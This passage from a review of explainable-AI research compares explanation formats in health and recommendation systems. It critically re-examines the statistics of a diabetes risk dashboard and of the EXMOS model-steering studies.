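Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate what an explanation contains from how it looks. They explained the predictions of QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Participants read about invented patients and saw explanations from two methods. One was SHAP. The other, Occlusion-1, changes one feature to a baseline value, leaves everything else alone and records the difference:

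$$e_i = f(\text{patient}) - f(\text{patient with feature } i \text{ at baseline})$$

Here *f* is the predicted risk, and the baseline is a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex. Every participant saw SHAP as a bar chart. Half also saw Occlusion-1 as a bar chart, and the other half saw it as a list of sentences. All versions included a short note on how to read the figures.

One of the invented patients, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing, has a predicted risk of 31.9%. According to the text version, difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%". The wording is simple but easy to misread. The figure is in percentage points, so without that symptom the model would have put her risk at 1.1%, but a reader might reasonably think it would have been about 24%. The six listed contributions also add up to about 108 points, over three times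 the risk they are supposed to explain. The formula calculates each contribution by removing one problem and leaving the others in place. Because the problems reinforce one another in this model, the list counts the same part of the risk several times.

SHAP contributions are additive, but an ordinary bar chart does not make that obvious. Collaris, Liang and colleagues note in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that waterfall and force plots can convey this property, though they may be more complicated. The term "visual explanation" thus covers charts that differ considerably in what they show and how hard they are to read.

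Rago and colleagues asked participants how well they thought they had understood each explanation, from 0 to 10.

| Average rating | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often the critical factor, and for the public, the evidence supports this. They rated the SHAP and Occlusion-1 charts almost the same, but rated the Occlusion-1 text about a point higher than the chart with the same content. Among the medical students, however, the Occlusion-1 chart had a slightly higher average than the text, although only the text scored significantly higher than the SHAP chart. The sample was probably too small to confirm the Occlusion-1 chart's advantage over the SHAP chart. For these students, the simpler content of Occlusion-1 may have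 mattered more than the text format.

To measure objective understanding, the researchers asked participants to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. Guessing would give a 25% success rate. The estimated rates were between 24% and 39%, and only the medical students judging Occlusion-1 were reliably above chance. Even so, most participants could use the explanation as a ranking to find the most important feature, and 72% of the public and 86% of the students got at least three out of four right.

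The test found no clear difference in how well people understood the two methods. Because Rago and colleagues pooled the chart and text versions of Occlusion-1, we can't tell whether text helped people choose the right definition. The public's higher ratings for text could reflect better understanding or the illusion found in the 2021 experiment.

### Formats tested with correct answers

*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of whether two formats help more than one. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect variables that affect one another. When the user enters an observation, the network updates the probabilities of the other variables. These changes can be hard to follow by eye, even in a small network.

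One of the study's invented networks concerns a skin condition called Dermascare. Learning that someone used a certain sunscreen raises the probability of the condition by 28 percentage points. The sunscreen itself protects the skin, lowering the probability by 4 points. But people who use it have probably been to a beach that can cause the condition, and this indirect route adds 32 points. The verbal explanation described the two routes in sentences, and the visual one coloured and animated the network's arrows. Both gave almost identical information, so the study mainly compared formats.

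The researchers randomly assigned 124 people to text, visuals, both or neither. Most had little or no experience with Bayesian networks, but all had passed a short tutorial. They earned 25p for each correct answer. The table gives odds ratios for three types of question. An odds ratio of 2.4 means someone who would get half the answers right in one group would get about 71% right in the other.

| What the question tests | Text vs neither | Visuals vs neither | Both vs neither | Both vs text | Both vs visuals |
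|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one observation | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 1.3 (p = 0.875) | 2.4 (p = 0.007) |
| How observations change each other's effects | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 1.3 (p = 0.909) | 1.9 (p = 0.128) |
| Routes by which an observation has its effect | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 2.2 (p = 0.075) | 2.0 (p = 0.168) |

Every explanation was much better than none. Text and visuals together had the highest estimate for each type of question, but their benefit over a single format was modest and mostly uncertain. The clearest gain came from adding text to visuals for questions about a single observation. Nyberg and colleagues also describe the combination's advantage over text alone as significant for questions about routes, but their detailed results give a p-value of 0.075.

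The test somewhat favoured text, because the questions were written and often used the same words as the explanation. The group that saw only visuals had also scored relatively low on a spatial reasoning test, though adjusting for this did not change the conclusions. None of the explanations significantly improved answers to a harder set of questions, which required participants to combine information about the routes with their own reasoning about a new observation. Participants had learned to find facts in the explanation but could not yet take the reasoning further.

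Usability ratings were 57.7 for text, 58.9 for visuals and 60.3 for both, compared with 50.2 for neither. Participants could evidently tell that some explanation was better than none, but their ratings would have been little help to a designer choosing between the formats, even for the questions on which the combination was clearly better than visuals.

Combining formats does not always help. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested explanations of recommendations made for a group of people with different tastes. Neither text nor text with a graph significantly improved objective or perceived understanding compared with no explanation. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested explanations in a clinical setting. When the AI's advice was wrong, text led to much worse results than saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. Participants who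 correctly rejected the AI's advice found the maps more useful the less correct the maps were, probably because an incoherent map signals an error. This pattern did not appear for text or for the two together. Adding fluent text to an incoherent map may therefore make an error less noticeable, although the combination did help when the explanation was insightful.

### Personality and the preference for visuals

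Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026), in *Visual or Textual*, asked 54 people to use both visual and textual explanations in CourseMapper, a system that recommends videos and articles to students. Participants marked concepts they did not understand in a course document, and the system searched for material with similar key phrases. The visual version explained the matches with coloured bands, word clouds and bar charts, the textual version described the same similarity scores in sentences, and no version combined the two.

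Average trust was 5.64 out of 7 with visuals and 5.28 with text, and average satisfaction was 4.21 out of 5 with visuals and 4.01 with text. Both differences were significant. Ratings of control and transparency were about the same for each format. When asked directly, 46 participants preferred the visuals and six preferred the text.

Participants may have preferred the visual version partly because it required less clicking. It displayed coloured bands next to each recommendation, while users of the textual version had to press a button to see the equivalent scores, and participants mentioned this as a reason for liking the visuals. Ain and colleagues also describe the higher trust as "appropriate", meaning that people follow good recommendations and reject bad ones, but their questionnaire measured only how much people trusted the system, not whether they trusted the right recommendations.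 As in the 2021 experiment, people liked the visuals, but this time we don't know whether they understood them.

The researchers examined ten personal characteristics. More agreeable people felt more in control with the visuals. Visuals increased trust and satisfaction among people with average or high conscientiousness, but not among the least conscientious. People who relied heavily on intuition trusted both formats about equally, whereas others trusted the visuals more. Need for cognition, familiarity with charts and self-rated technical expertise did not significantly affect how people responded to the two formats.

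Ten characteristics and four outcomes gave 40 possible effects of this kind, of which four were significant. Chance alone would produce about two. The four effects were only just significant and would not remain so after a correction for false discoveries across all 40. Ain and colleagues say their results remained significant after a correction of this type, which presumably covered fewer tests.

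Ain and colleagues' result for need for cognition does not contradict the pain study, because they compared text with visuals, while the pain study compared one format with two. Still, neither study gives designers a reliable rule for deciding who should see which format, and automatic tailoring would need stronger evidence. Ain and colleagues emphasise that the visuals worked well for most people regardless of personality.

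### Added words and added information about the data

None of these experiments combined data-centric with model-centric content. Two of the systems had no training data of the usual kind, because health specialists supplied the rules for the pain app and Nyberg and colleagues built their networks by hand. QCancer is a statistical model, but participants saw only how its inputs affected the predicted risk.

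In the earlier glucose example, the sentence "Glucose adds 20 percentage points to this patient's risk, compared with the average" under the SHAP bar would only restate the bar in words. The sentence "Four of the ten glucose values are recorded as zero" would add information about the data. If users did better after seeing the sentence about the zeros, the improvement might come from that information, from reading text alongside the chart, or from both.

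The pain study has a similar problem even as a test of format, because its text and chart gave different information. The chart showed which themes the app had found in the user's answers, while the text also explained that negative emotions can make pain feel worse and that mindfulness can help. People who liked having both may have liked the extra information more than the combination of text and chart. Nyberg and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by giving nearly the same information in each format.

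An experiment on data-centric and model-centric content could use four screens: a SHAP chart, the same chart with a sentence restating it, the SHAP chart with a histogram of the training data, and both graphics with a sentence restating each. Comparing the first screen with the third, and the second with the fourth, would show the effect of adding information about the training data while keeping the format the same. The fuller screens would still have more to read, so researchers would also need to record time and workload.

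They would also need questions with correct answers, such as "Is this patient's glucose higher than most of the measured values?"

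## A diabetes dashboard for healthcare workers and patients

In a 2023 study, Bhattacharya and Stiglic had healthcare workers and patients try a dashboard that estimates a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes and combines data-centric and model-centric explanations. They asked participants questions about the dashboard that had correct answers. Everyone saw the same five panels, so the study can show how well people did with the whole dashboard, but not how much they gained from having both kinds of explanation.

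The model is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The researchers trained it on records of medical examinations from five Slovenian primary care institutions. The records contained measurements such as blood glucose and waist circumference, and patients' answers to a questionnaire about their habits. The model classified 91% of the test cases correctly.

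### What healthcare workers asked for

The design began with a one-hour focus group of four healthcare workers in Maribor, Slovenia. The researchers showed them a dashboard of SHAP values, adapted from AHMoSe, a tool for choosing between prediction models. The participants found the charts too complex and detailed. They wanted to see only the factors raising a patient's risk, in simple charts and text they could also show the patient.

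They also said that reading several medical reports to assess one patient took too long, and that they wanted to see how that patient compared with others. They wanted help suggesting ways to reduce the risk and showing patients how serious their condition was. The researchers turned these needs into four tasks: judging a patient's risk, suggesting actions, explaining the prediction, and comparing the patient with other patients.

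### One patient in five panels

The patient in the first prototype had a blood sugar of 7.5, presumably in millimoles per litre, and a high predicted risk. Suppose that she is also 1.70 metres tall, has a BMI of 31 and gets little exercise. (These last details are invented.)

The first panel, Patient Information, lists the patient's details beside a ring chart of their predicted risk of diabetes. The ring is red for high risk (above 75%), orange for moderate risk (50% to 75%) and green for anything lower. These bands are rather coarse. The ring changes colour when the risk falls from 76% to 74% but not when it falls from 74% to 51%, and it is green for a patient with a 45% risk.

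Patient Summary shows each of the patient's measurements on a chart of the values for all patients in the records. Her blood sugar of 7.5 falls in the red part of its chart because it is above the range that health experts recommended. Bhattacharya and Stiglic call this a local explanation with a global perspective. Users can also change a value and see how the predicted risk changes. One interviewee lowered the blood sugar to 5.8 and saw the risk fall to moderate.

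The third panel, Important Risk Factors, shows SHAP scores as percentages, with red for factors that raise the risk and green for those that lower it. A short note compares each value with the recommended range. Recommendations to Reduce Risk lists counterfactuals in words. For example, a change in physical activity from "low" to "moderate" appears as advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day. Each recommendation has an estimate of how much it would reduce the risk and a label, "easy" or "difficult". The last panel, Risk Recovery, uses the patient's past records to plot how the predicted risk has changed over time.

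### Limiting the advice to what a patient can change

The SHAP panel and the recommendations cover only what the researchers call actionable variables, such as BMI, waist circumference and physical activity. They leave out age, gender and region, so that a patient isn't advised to reduce her risk by becoming 30 years younger. The researchers also used the data to set limits to stop the algorithm from suggesting absurd values.

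The restriction makes the SHAP panel's explanation incomplete. SHAP contributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average only if all of them are included. Suppose the average risk is 30% and this patient's is 80%, with age contributing 20 of the extra 50 percentage points, blood sugar 20 and BMI 10. A panel without age accounts for only 30 of the 50 points. It gives the patient a sensible list of things to work on, but explains poorly why the model rated her risk so high. She could easily blame her habits for the risk when much of it comes from her age.

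The "easy" and "difficult" labels follow a simple rule. For a measurement, the dashboard calculates

$$\text{percentage change} = \frac{\text{recommended value} - \text{current value}}{\text{current value}} \times 100$$

and labels anything within 10% in either direction as easy. For a habit with ordered levels, a move to the next level is easy and a larger one is difficult.

| Change | Size | Label |
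|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar from 7.5 to 5.8 | −22.7% | Difficult |
| Blood sugar from 7.5 to 6.8 | −9.3% | Easy |
| BMI from 31 to 28 | −9.7% | Easy |
| Physical activity from low to moderate | One level | Easy |
| Physical activity from low to high | Two levels | Difficult |

At her height, going from a BMI of 31 to 28 means losing nearly nine kilograms, which few people would call easy. The rule measures how much a number changes, but losing ten per cent of one's weight may take far more effort than changing another measure by ten per cent. The rule also gives the same change the same label for every patient. Half an hour of daily exercise counts as one step up from a low level of activity for both a healthy office worker and someone with severe arthritis in both knees.

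Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, argue that excluding age or race for everyone is not enough, because what one person can change another may not. They write the search for advice to a person *u* as

$$\min_{A}\ \text{cost}_u(A) \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x_u^{CF}) \neq h(x_u),\quad A \in \mathcal{F}_u,\quad x_u^{CF} \in \mathcal{P}$$

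*A* is the action and *h* is the model's decision. The *x* with the superscript *CF* is the person's record after the action, and the other *x* is the record before it. The algorithm looks for the easiest action for this person that changes the decision, belongs to the set 𝓕 of things the person can do, and leads to a record in the set 𝓟 of plausible records. The dashboard uses one version of 𝓕 for all patients. Budde and colleagues would ask each person beforehand which features they cannot change and how hard the others are to change.

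In experiments on synthetic and real datasets, Budde and colleagues found that personal limits, which rule out changes to some features for an individual, could also make the advice substantially less plausible and less likely to change the decision. Some people may have no good option left. Preferences about difficulty had a smaller negative effect, but they did not stop the algorithm from recommending changes to the features that people least wanted to change.

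Some evidence from users suggests that designers are bad at guessing how hard a change is. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 online workers pairs of recommendations for a rejected loan applicant. One recommendation in each pair involved less total change. The other was easier according to weights the researchers had chosen to reflect how hard each feature was to change. Participants preferred the second kind only 36% of the time. One, for example, would rather have moved from a private-sector to a government job than borrow less, which the researchers had not anticipated when setting the weights. Participants chose the smaller change in most of the remaining cases, but a rule that is right about 64% of the time is not very good when there are only two options. The researchers then used a second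 study of 41 people to develop a model with personal weights and personal limits on acceptable changes, which predicted 84% of preferences. These results are about loans and may not apply to health, and nobody has run the same check on the 10% rule.

A patient also can't directly set her blood sugar to 5.8. She can eat differently, exercise or take medication, and her blood sugar may then fall. If she exercises more, her BMI and waist circumference may also change. A what-if control that alters only physical activity therefore describes a patient whose other measurements stay the same when she starts exercising. *RealAC* (2025), a method for generating counterfactuals, tries to keep linked features consistent for this reason. Its example of an inconsistent counterfactual is advice to take more steps without walking any further.

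Even consistent advice may not work, because the model predicts diabetes from associations in its records, which need not be causal. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) showed this problem in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, using 20,000 simulated patients and a model that predicted kidney disease. In the simulation, diabetes caused kidney disease and also led doctors to prescribe insulin. The model had no data on diabetes, so it used insulin as a proxy, and SHAP ranked insulin as the most important input. Stopping insulin would lower a diabetic patient's predicted risk but probably make her more ill. Patients can change whether they take insulin, so restricting explanations to actionable variables would not have prevented advice to stop it.

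The dashboard's advice is much safer, since doctors have good independent reasons to recommend exercise and weight loss. But the risk reduction beside each recommendation is just the change in the model's output when its input changes. Patients are likely to mistake it for a trial's estimate of how much they would benefit.

### Eleven interviews about the first prototype

Bhattacharya and Stiglic tried a clickable mock-up of the dashboard in interviews with 11 people from the University of Maribor who had backgrounds in nursing and patient care. The interviews lasted 45 to 70 minutes. Eight participants were in their twenties, and only one had specific experience in preventing diabetes.

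All 11 participants could state the patient's overall risk and explain why it was high, and ten could suggest an action. Three could not say whether her condition was improving. Five could not compare her with other patients, and six did not discover that they could lower the blood sugar value to see the effect. The researchers blamed the last failure mostly on the mock-up, whose interactive parts were hard to find.

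The population charts caused some confusion. One participant, unsure about the distribution, asked, "what does the peak mean?" Risk Recovery was harder to understand, and some participants said they did not know what it meant. Only five considered it trustworthy.

All participants explained the high risk by pointing to measurements above the recommended range and to the colour red. These explanations describe the patient's health well, but they do not show that participants understood the model. If the blood sugar reading of 7.5 was a fasting value in millimoles per litre, it was already above the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes, so a nurse could have explained the high risk from the blood test alone. Most participants also used what they already knew to suggest actions. One proposed a diet because the blood sugar was the reddest item on the screen. Another noted that the dashboard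 included nothing about the patient's diet or medication.

Bhattacharya and Stiglic report that participants preferred Patient Summary to the recommendations when suggesting actions, because the recommendations seemed generic. One participant called them "a general suggestion for everyone". But in the researchers' list of the panels each person used, eight of the ten people who suggested an action used the recommendations, four of them exclusively, and six used Patient Summary. To explain the prediction, nine of the 11 used Patient Summary and seven used the SHAP panel, so participants did not neglect the model-centric panels.

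The researchers then built a working web version. They added icons marking the interactive parts and short descriptions of every panel. They let users change values in the SHAP panel too, because participants had found it less actionable than Patient Summary.

### Forty-five healthcare workers and 51 patients

For the online study, the researchers recruited 45 nurses, physicians and other healthcare workers from 15 countries, and 51 people diagnosed with diabetes at least six months earlier. Nearly half of the patients had lived with the disease for more than ten years. The dashboard was meant to predict diabetes, which the patients already had, so they stood in for the people at risk who might eventually use it.

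Participants explored the dashboard, did the four tasks and justified their answers. The researchers counted an answer as sufficiently justified if it gave all the correct reasons and no unnecessary ones. A correct answer that left out some reasons or added unnecessary ones counted as correct but insufficiently justified. Lucky guesses did not count as correct. The percentages below are shares of the whole group.

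| Task | Healthcare workers: correct | Of which insufficiently justified | Patients: correct | Of which insufficiently justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 91.1% | 6.7% | 76.5% | 13.7% |
| Suggesting actions | 100% | 31.1% | 88.2% | 43.1% |
| Explaining the prediction | 95.6% | 4.4% | 88.2% | 21.6% |
| Comparing patients | 73.3% | 11.1% | 64.7% | 9.8% |

Of the tasks in the table, suggesting actions had the highest success rate and the most weak justifications. Nearly everyone knows that a person at risk of diabetes should exercise more and eat better, so a correct suggestion is weak evidence that someone understood the dashboard. The study had no group that did the tasks without explanations, so it did not measure how well people could do using common knowledge.

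The comparison task was hard for both groups. Nine healthcare workers gave wrong answers, and the researchers traced many of these errors to workers opening patient records one by one and comparing the numbers by hand instead of reading the population charts in Patient Summary. The charts were meant to make this unnecessary, but these users either did not notice them or did not understand what they were for.

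Bhattacharya and Stiglic also report that patients over 50 struggled. 58% of them failed to give a sufficient explanation when suggesting actions, and 50% failed when comparing patients. The researchers suggest simplifying the dashboard further for this group. The 50% must include wrong answers, because only five patients in the whole study gave a correct but insufficiently justified comparison. If we count wrong answers for everyone, 45% of all patients lacked a sufficiently justified comparison, and 55% lacked a sufficiently justified action. If the researchers counted both tasks in the same way, older patients did only a little worse than the rest.

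### Testing against a target and testing one group against another

The researchers aimed for a success rate above 80% and tested each group separately against that target. They concluded that healthcare workers exceeded it on every task except comparing patients, and that patients exceeded it when suggesting actions and explaining predictions.

The result for patients depends on a detail of the test. It divides the distance from the target by a standard error, which measures how much a success rate would vary by chance. Bhattacharya and Stiglic calculated the standard error from the observed rate. This breaks down when everyone is right: the standard error is then zero, and the paper reports a z-value of infinity for the 45 healthcare workers who all suggested a suitable action. The usual method calculates the standard error from the target, since the test asks what would happen if the true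 rate were 80%. For the 45 out of 51 patients who succeeded at each of the two tasks, this gives

$$z = \frac{0.882 - 0.80}{\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.20 / 51}} \approx 1.47$$

with a one-sided p-value of about 0.07, compared with the published 0.034. By this calculation, which does not come from the paper, healthcare workers still pass the same three tests, but patients do not clearly exceed the target on any task.

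Nor did the researchers test the groups against each other. It is tempting to do so by noting that healthcare workers passed the test for judging risk and patients failed it, but one group can pass and another fail when the difference between them is well within the range of chance. A direct comparison pools the two groups, in which 80 of 96 people judged the risk correctly, or 83.3%:

$$z = \frac{0.911 - 0.765}{\sqrt{0.833 \times 0.167 \times \left(\frac{1}{45} + \frac{1}{51}\right)}} \approx 1.92$$

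The two-sided p-value is about 0.055, just above the conventional limit of 0.05, and the data are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 30 percentage points. Bhattacharya and Stiglic do not report this p-value. Like the corrected test above, it is calculated here from the published counts. The differences in explaining predictions and comparing patients are further from significance. For suggesting actions, an exact test, which suits small numbers of errors better, gives a p-value of about 0.03, but this would not be significant after correcting for testing four tasks.

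The groups differ more clearly in how well they justified their answers. Patients could often reach the right answer but had more trouble than healthcare workers explaining why it was right. If we count only sufficiently justified answers, healthcare workers lead by 22 percentage points in judging risk, by 24 in both suggesting actions and explaining predictions, and by only 7 in the task of comparing patients. In the same pooled test, the difference in explaining predictions has a p-value of about 0.004 and remains significant after the correction.

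Age or education, rather than medical expertise, may explain this. Twenty-three of the 51 patients were over 50, compared with six of the 45 healthcare workers. All the healthcare workers had a degree, while 21 patients had finished their education at high school. Graduates in any subject tend to do well at tasks like writing a complete justification in an online form.

### Which panels people used and liked

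Healthcare workers mostly used Risk Recovery to judge the risk, and Patient Summary to explain predictions and compare patients. Patients differed most from healthcare workers when suggesting actions, a task for which 68.6% of patients used the recommendations. Some patients said they used the recommendation list for quick suggestions and the data-centric panels for more detail on why the suggestions would help. These comments are the study's best evidence that patients found a use for both kinds of explanation.

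Most healthcare workers (64.4%) and patients (68.6%) chose Patient Summary as the most actionable panel. The table below shows the share of healthcare workers, then of patients, who gave each panel the highest of four ratings.

| Panel | Researchers' classification | Very easy to understand | Always useful | Always trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Information | Data-centric | 56% / 63% | 60% / 78% | 67% / 75% |
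| Patient Summary | Data-centric | 64% / 65% | 78% / 75% | 69% / 78% |
| Important Risk Factors | Feature importance | 60% / 59% | 67% / 71% | 64% / 69% |
| Recommendations | Counterfactual | 62% / 65% | 60% / 67% | 58% / 67% |
| Risk Recovery | Data-centric | 47% / 51% | 49% / 59% | 51% / 59% |

Bhattacharya and Stiglic conclude that participants preferred the data-centric explanations, and suggest that such explanations are more trustworthy and useful than feature importance, especially in healthcare. The ratings support a narrower claim, because participants liked Patient Summary but both groups rated Risk Recovery, which the researchers also classify as data-centric, lowest on every measure. Many of the other differences are tiny. For example, 29 healthcare workers found Patient Summary very easy to understand, 28 said the same of the recommendations and 27 of the SHAP panel. The researchers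 also report that patients found Patient Summary and the SHAP panel the easiest to understand, but in their figures the recommendations tie with Patient Summary and the SHAP panel ranks below both.

It is also hard to say what people liked about Patient Summary, because the panel combines different kinds of information. Its population charts are data-centric, but its recommended ranges come from health experts, not from the training data or the model. Users can also change a value and see the new predicted risk, which shows how the model behaves. Bhattacharya and Stiglic count this as data-centric, but it is model-centric in the sense used here, so their most popular panel is itself a small hybrid explanation.

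The recommended ranges may have mattered most. Participants usually justified their answers by comparing a patient's values with the recommended ones, and found the colours more useful than the charts of the data. Unlike the focus group in Maribor, cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP charts once someone had explained the units, but several wanted normal or threshold values beside them. "It would be complete for me if normal ranges were included", one said. A SHAP chart with a coloured reference range might have done as well as Patient Summary, but nobody tested one.

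Forty-four of the 45 healthcare workers and 48 of the 51 patients were positive about using the dashboard. This is encouraging for a screening tool, though people often praise a prototype when they have nothing to compare it with. *Improving Trust in AI-Driven Diabetes Prediction* reports similarly high satisfaction among general users and health professionals with a tool that offers SHAP percentages and personal counterfactuals but does not describe the training data. High satisfaction therefore does not show whether the data-centric panels were needed.

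The main problem, which Bhattacharya and Stiglic acknowledge, is that participants judged every panel as part of the same dashboard, so the strengths of one explanation could have concealed the weaknesses of another. A patient may have rated the recommendations highly because Patient Summary had already shown her which measurements were in the red, or trusted Patient Summary because the recommendations agreed with it. The researchers planned to study each explanation on its own, and in their next project they gave different dashboards to separate groups of healthcare workers.

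## Three explanation dashboards for improving a diabetes model

In the next project, Bhattacharya and colleagues compared a data-centric dashboard, a model-centric dashboard and a hybrid of the two. They called the system EXMOS, short for explanatory model steering. Users read global explanations rather than assessing individual patients, then edited the training data and retrained the model to make it more accurate. The researchers measured how well users did in an experiment with 70 people, and interviewed 30 others to look for the reasons.

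The hybrid group improved the model most often and found the task more demanding than the other groups did. But the published statistics contain several errors, one of which affects the most important comparison, between the hybrid and data-centric dashboards.

### Faulty records and a model with 80% accuracy

The Pima dataset has eight variables, and a zero usually means that the measurement was not taken. *Medical-informed machine learning* notes ethical concerns about how the data was collected and gives the share of missing values for each variable. The last column converts these shares into numbers of patients.

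| Variable | Missing | Patients affected |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin, two hours into a glucose test | 48.70% | 374 |
| Skin-fold thickness | 29.56% | 227 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 4.55% | 35 |
| BMI | 1.43% | 11 |
| Glucose, two hours into the test | 0.65% | 5 |

The best fix therefore depends on the variable. Filtering out patients with a glucose of zero removes five records, but doing so for insulin removes nearly half the dataset. Dropping insulin as an input keeps all the patients. A statistician might instead replace the missing values with the median of the measured ones, as *Predicting Type 2 Diabetes Using Logistic Regression and Machine Learning Approaches* does.

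The model was a random forest, which trains many decision trees on different samples of the data and combines their votes. It classified 84% of its training records correctly and 80% of the test records, which the researchers had kept out of training. For comparison, 268 of the 768 women had diabetes, so always answering "no diabetes" would be right for 65% of them. Among the other algorithms the researchers had tried, XGBoost scored 100% on the training records but 73% on the test records, a sign that it had memorised its examples. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, scored 79% on the test records, one point below the random forest.

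### Five panels on three dashboards

| Panel | What it shows | Data-centric | Model-centric | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Insights | Percentages of extreme or biased values in each variable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data Density Distribution | A chart of each variable, with its average and abnormal values | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data Quality | An overall rating of good, moderate or poor | Yes | No | Yes |
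| Top Decision Rules | If-then rules from a surrogate model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Important Risk Factors | Global SHAP scores for each variable | No | Yes | Yes |

The quality rating comes from a score that can give equal weight to problems such as outliers, duplicate information, skewed variables and an imbalance between diabetic and non-diabetic patients. A score above 80 is good and one below 50 is poor. Equal weights are easy to explain, but with them, a slightly skewed variable counts as much as one in which half the values are false.

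The risk-factor panel separates factors a patient can change from those they can't, such as age. All three dashboards also show the model's test accuracy, the number of patients and variables in the training data, and the change in accuracy since the previous version.

From the dashboard, users went to one of two editing screens. On the manual screen, they could leave out a variable or use sliders to set its lowest and highest acceptable values. For example, a nurse might remove blood pressure or exclude patients over 80. On the automated screen, users picked problems from a list and let an algorithm correct them. One algorithm, SMOTE, evens out the classes by creating artificial records for the smaller one. The system then retrained the model, updated the accuracy and redrew all the explanations. Users could keep the changes, try others or go back to the original settings. Bhattacharya,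 Stumpf and Verbert (2024), in *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI*, also mention guardrails against abrupt changes to the training data.

The editing screens also contained data-centric explanations. The manual screen charted each variable, and the automated screen described every problem, estimated its impact and showed the data before and after correction. All three groups had these screens, so everyone had information about the data, whichever dashboard they had seen beforehand. This may have made the differences between the groups smaller.

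### Seventy healthcare workers and a 15-minute task

The researchers recruited 92 volunteers through the Faculty of Health Science at the University of Maribor. They were nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees who had experience with diabetes patients. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a dashboard and later excluded 22 who had not answered every question or completed the tasks. That left 25 in the data-centric group, 27 in the model-centric group and 18 in the hybrid group. Of these 70, 63 were under 30. No patients, other lay users or machine-learning experts took part.

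After watching tutorial videos and exploring the system, participants had 15 minutes to raise the displayed accuracy as far as possible. They could retrain the model as often as they liked, and the researchers asked them to return to their best version before finishing.

Final accuracy differed between the groups in an overall test (p = 0.004). The researchers then compared the groups in pairs with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks people by their results and ignores how far apart those results are. Because they made three comparisons, they lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0167.

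The test statistic, *U*, is a count of wins. Pairing each of the 18 hybrid users with each of the 25 data-centric users gives 450 pairs. The published *U* is 142.5, meaning that the data-centric user finished with the higher accuracy in 142.5 pairs, with ties counting as half. The hybrid user did so in the other 307.5, or 68%. If the dashboards made no difference, each side would win about 225. The usual approximation for the p-value divides the distance from 225 by the amount that *U* would vary by chance:

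$$z = \frac{225 - 142.5}{\sqrt{25 \times 18 \times 44 / 12}} \approx 2.03$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, but the published figure is 0.004.

| Comparison of final accuracy | Pairs won by the first group | Published p-value | Recalculated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid against data-centric | 68% | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid against model-centric | 78% | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Data-centric against model-centric | 63% | 0.102 | 0.10 |

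The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point. The same calculation reproduces the paper's p-values for workload, trust and understanding almost exactly. It also shows a second error of this kind in the comparison of how long hybrid and data-centric users spent on the dashboard, where the published p-value of 0.003 should be about 0.03. The *U* values seem correct, because together they give an overall test statistic of 10.7, close to the published 10.89, and tied scores can account for the difference.

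With the corrected figure, the hybrid group still clearly did better than the model-centric group, but its lead over the data-centric group no longer passes the researchers' threshold. Although that lead may well be real, the evidence that hybrid explanations beat data-centric ones is much weaker than the paper suggests.

The figures for how many people improved the model at all have a less serious problem. Bhattacharya and colleagues report 88.8% for the hybrid group, 59.25% for the data-centric group and 40% for the model-centric group. These percentages match 16 out of 18, 16 out of 27 and 10 out of 25, but the paper gives the data-centric group 25 members and the model-centric group 27. Perhaps the researchers mixed up successes and failures. If 10 of the 25 data-centric users and 16 of the 27 model-centric users failed to improve the model, the success rates would be 60% and 41%, very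 close to the reported ones.

The exclusions could matter more, because they may have removed more people from the hybrid group than from the other two. If the three groups started with 30 or 31 people each, the hybrid group lost around 40% and the others lost less than 20%. People overwhelmed by the fuller dashboard would have been the most likely to leave the task unfinished. Removing them would leave a more persistent hybrid group, which might have done better with any dashboard. But the groups may also have been unequal from the start, since a random draw can easily produce sizes like these. Counts of the exclusions in each group would show whether the losses were uneven.

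### More attempts at the same target

The researchers also calculated the effectiveness and efficiency of each kind of editing. Effectiveness is the share of attempts that raised accuracy above its starting value. They define efficiency as the total time users spent hovering over the screen divided by the number of successful attempts, so a lower figure is better.

| | Data-centric | Model-centric | Hybrid |
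|---|---|---|---|
| Manual editing: effectiveness | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Manual editing: efficiency | 17.72 | 42.23 | 15.28 |
| Automated editing: effectiveness | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Automated editing: efficiency | 61.58 | 62.25 | 33.08 |

The hybrid group did best on all four measures and the model-centric group did worst. Manual editing worked better than automated editing in every group, though participants chose freely between them. A follow-up, *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts (2025)*, examines the editing methods.

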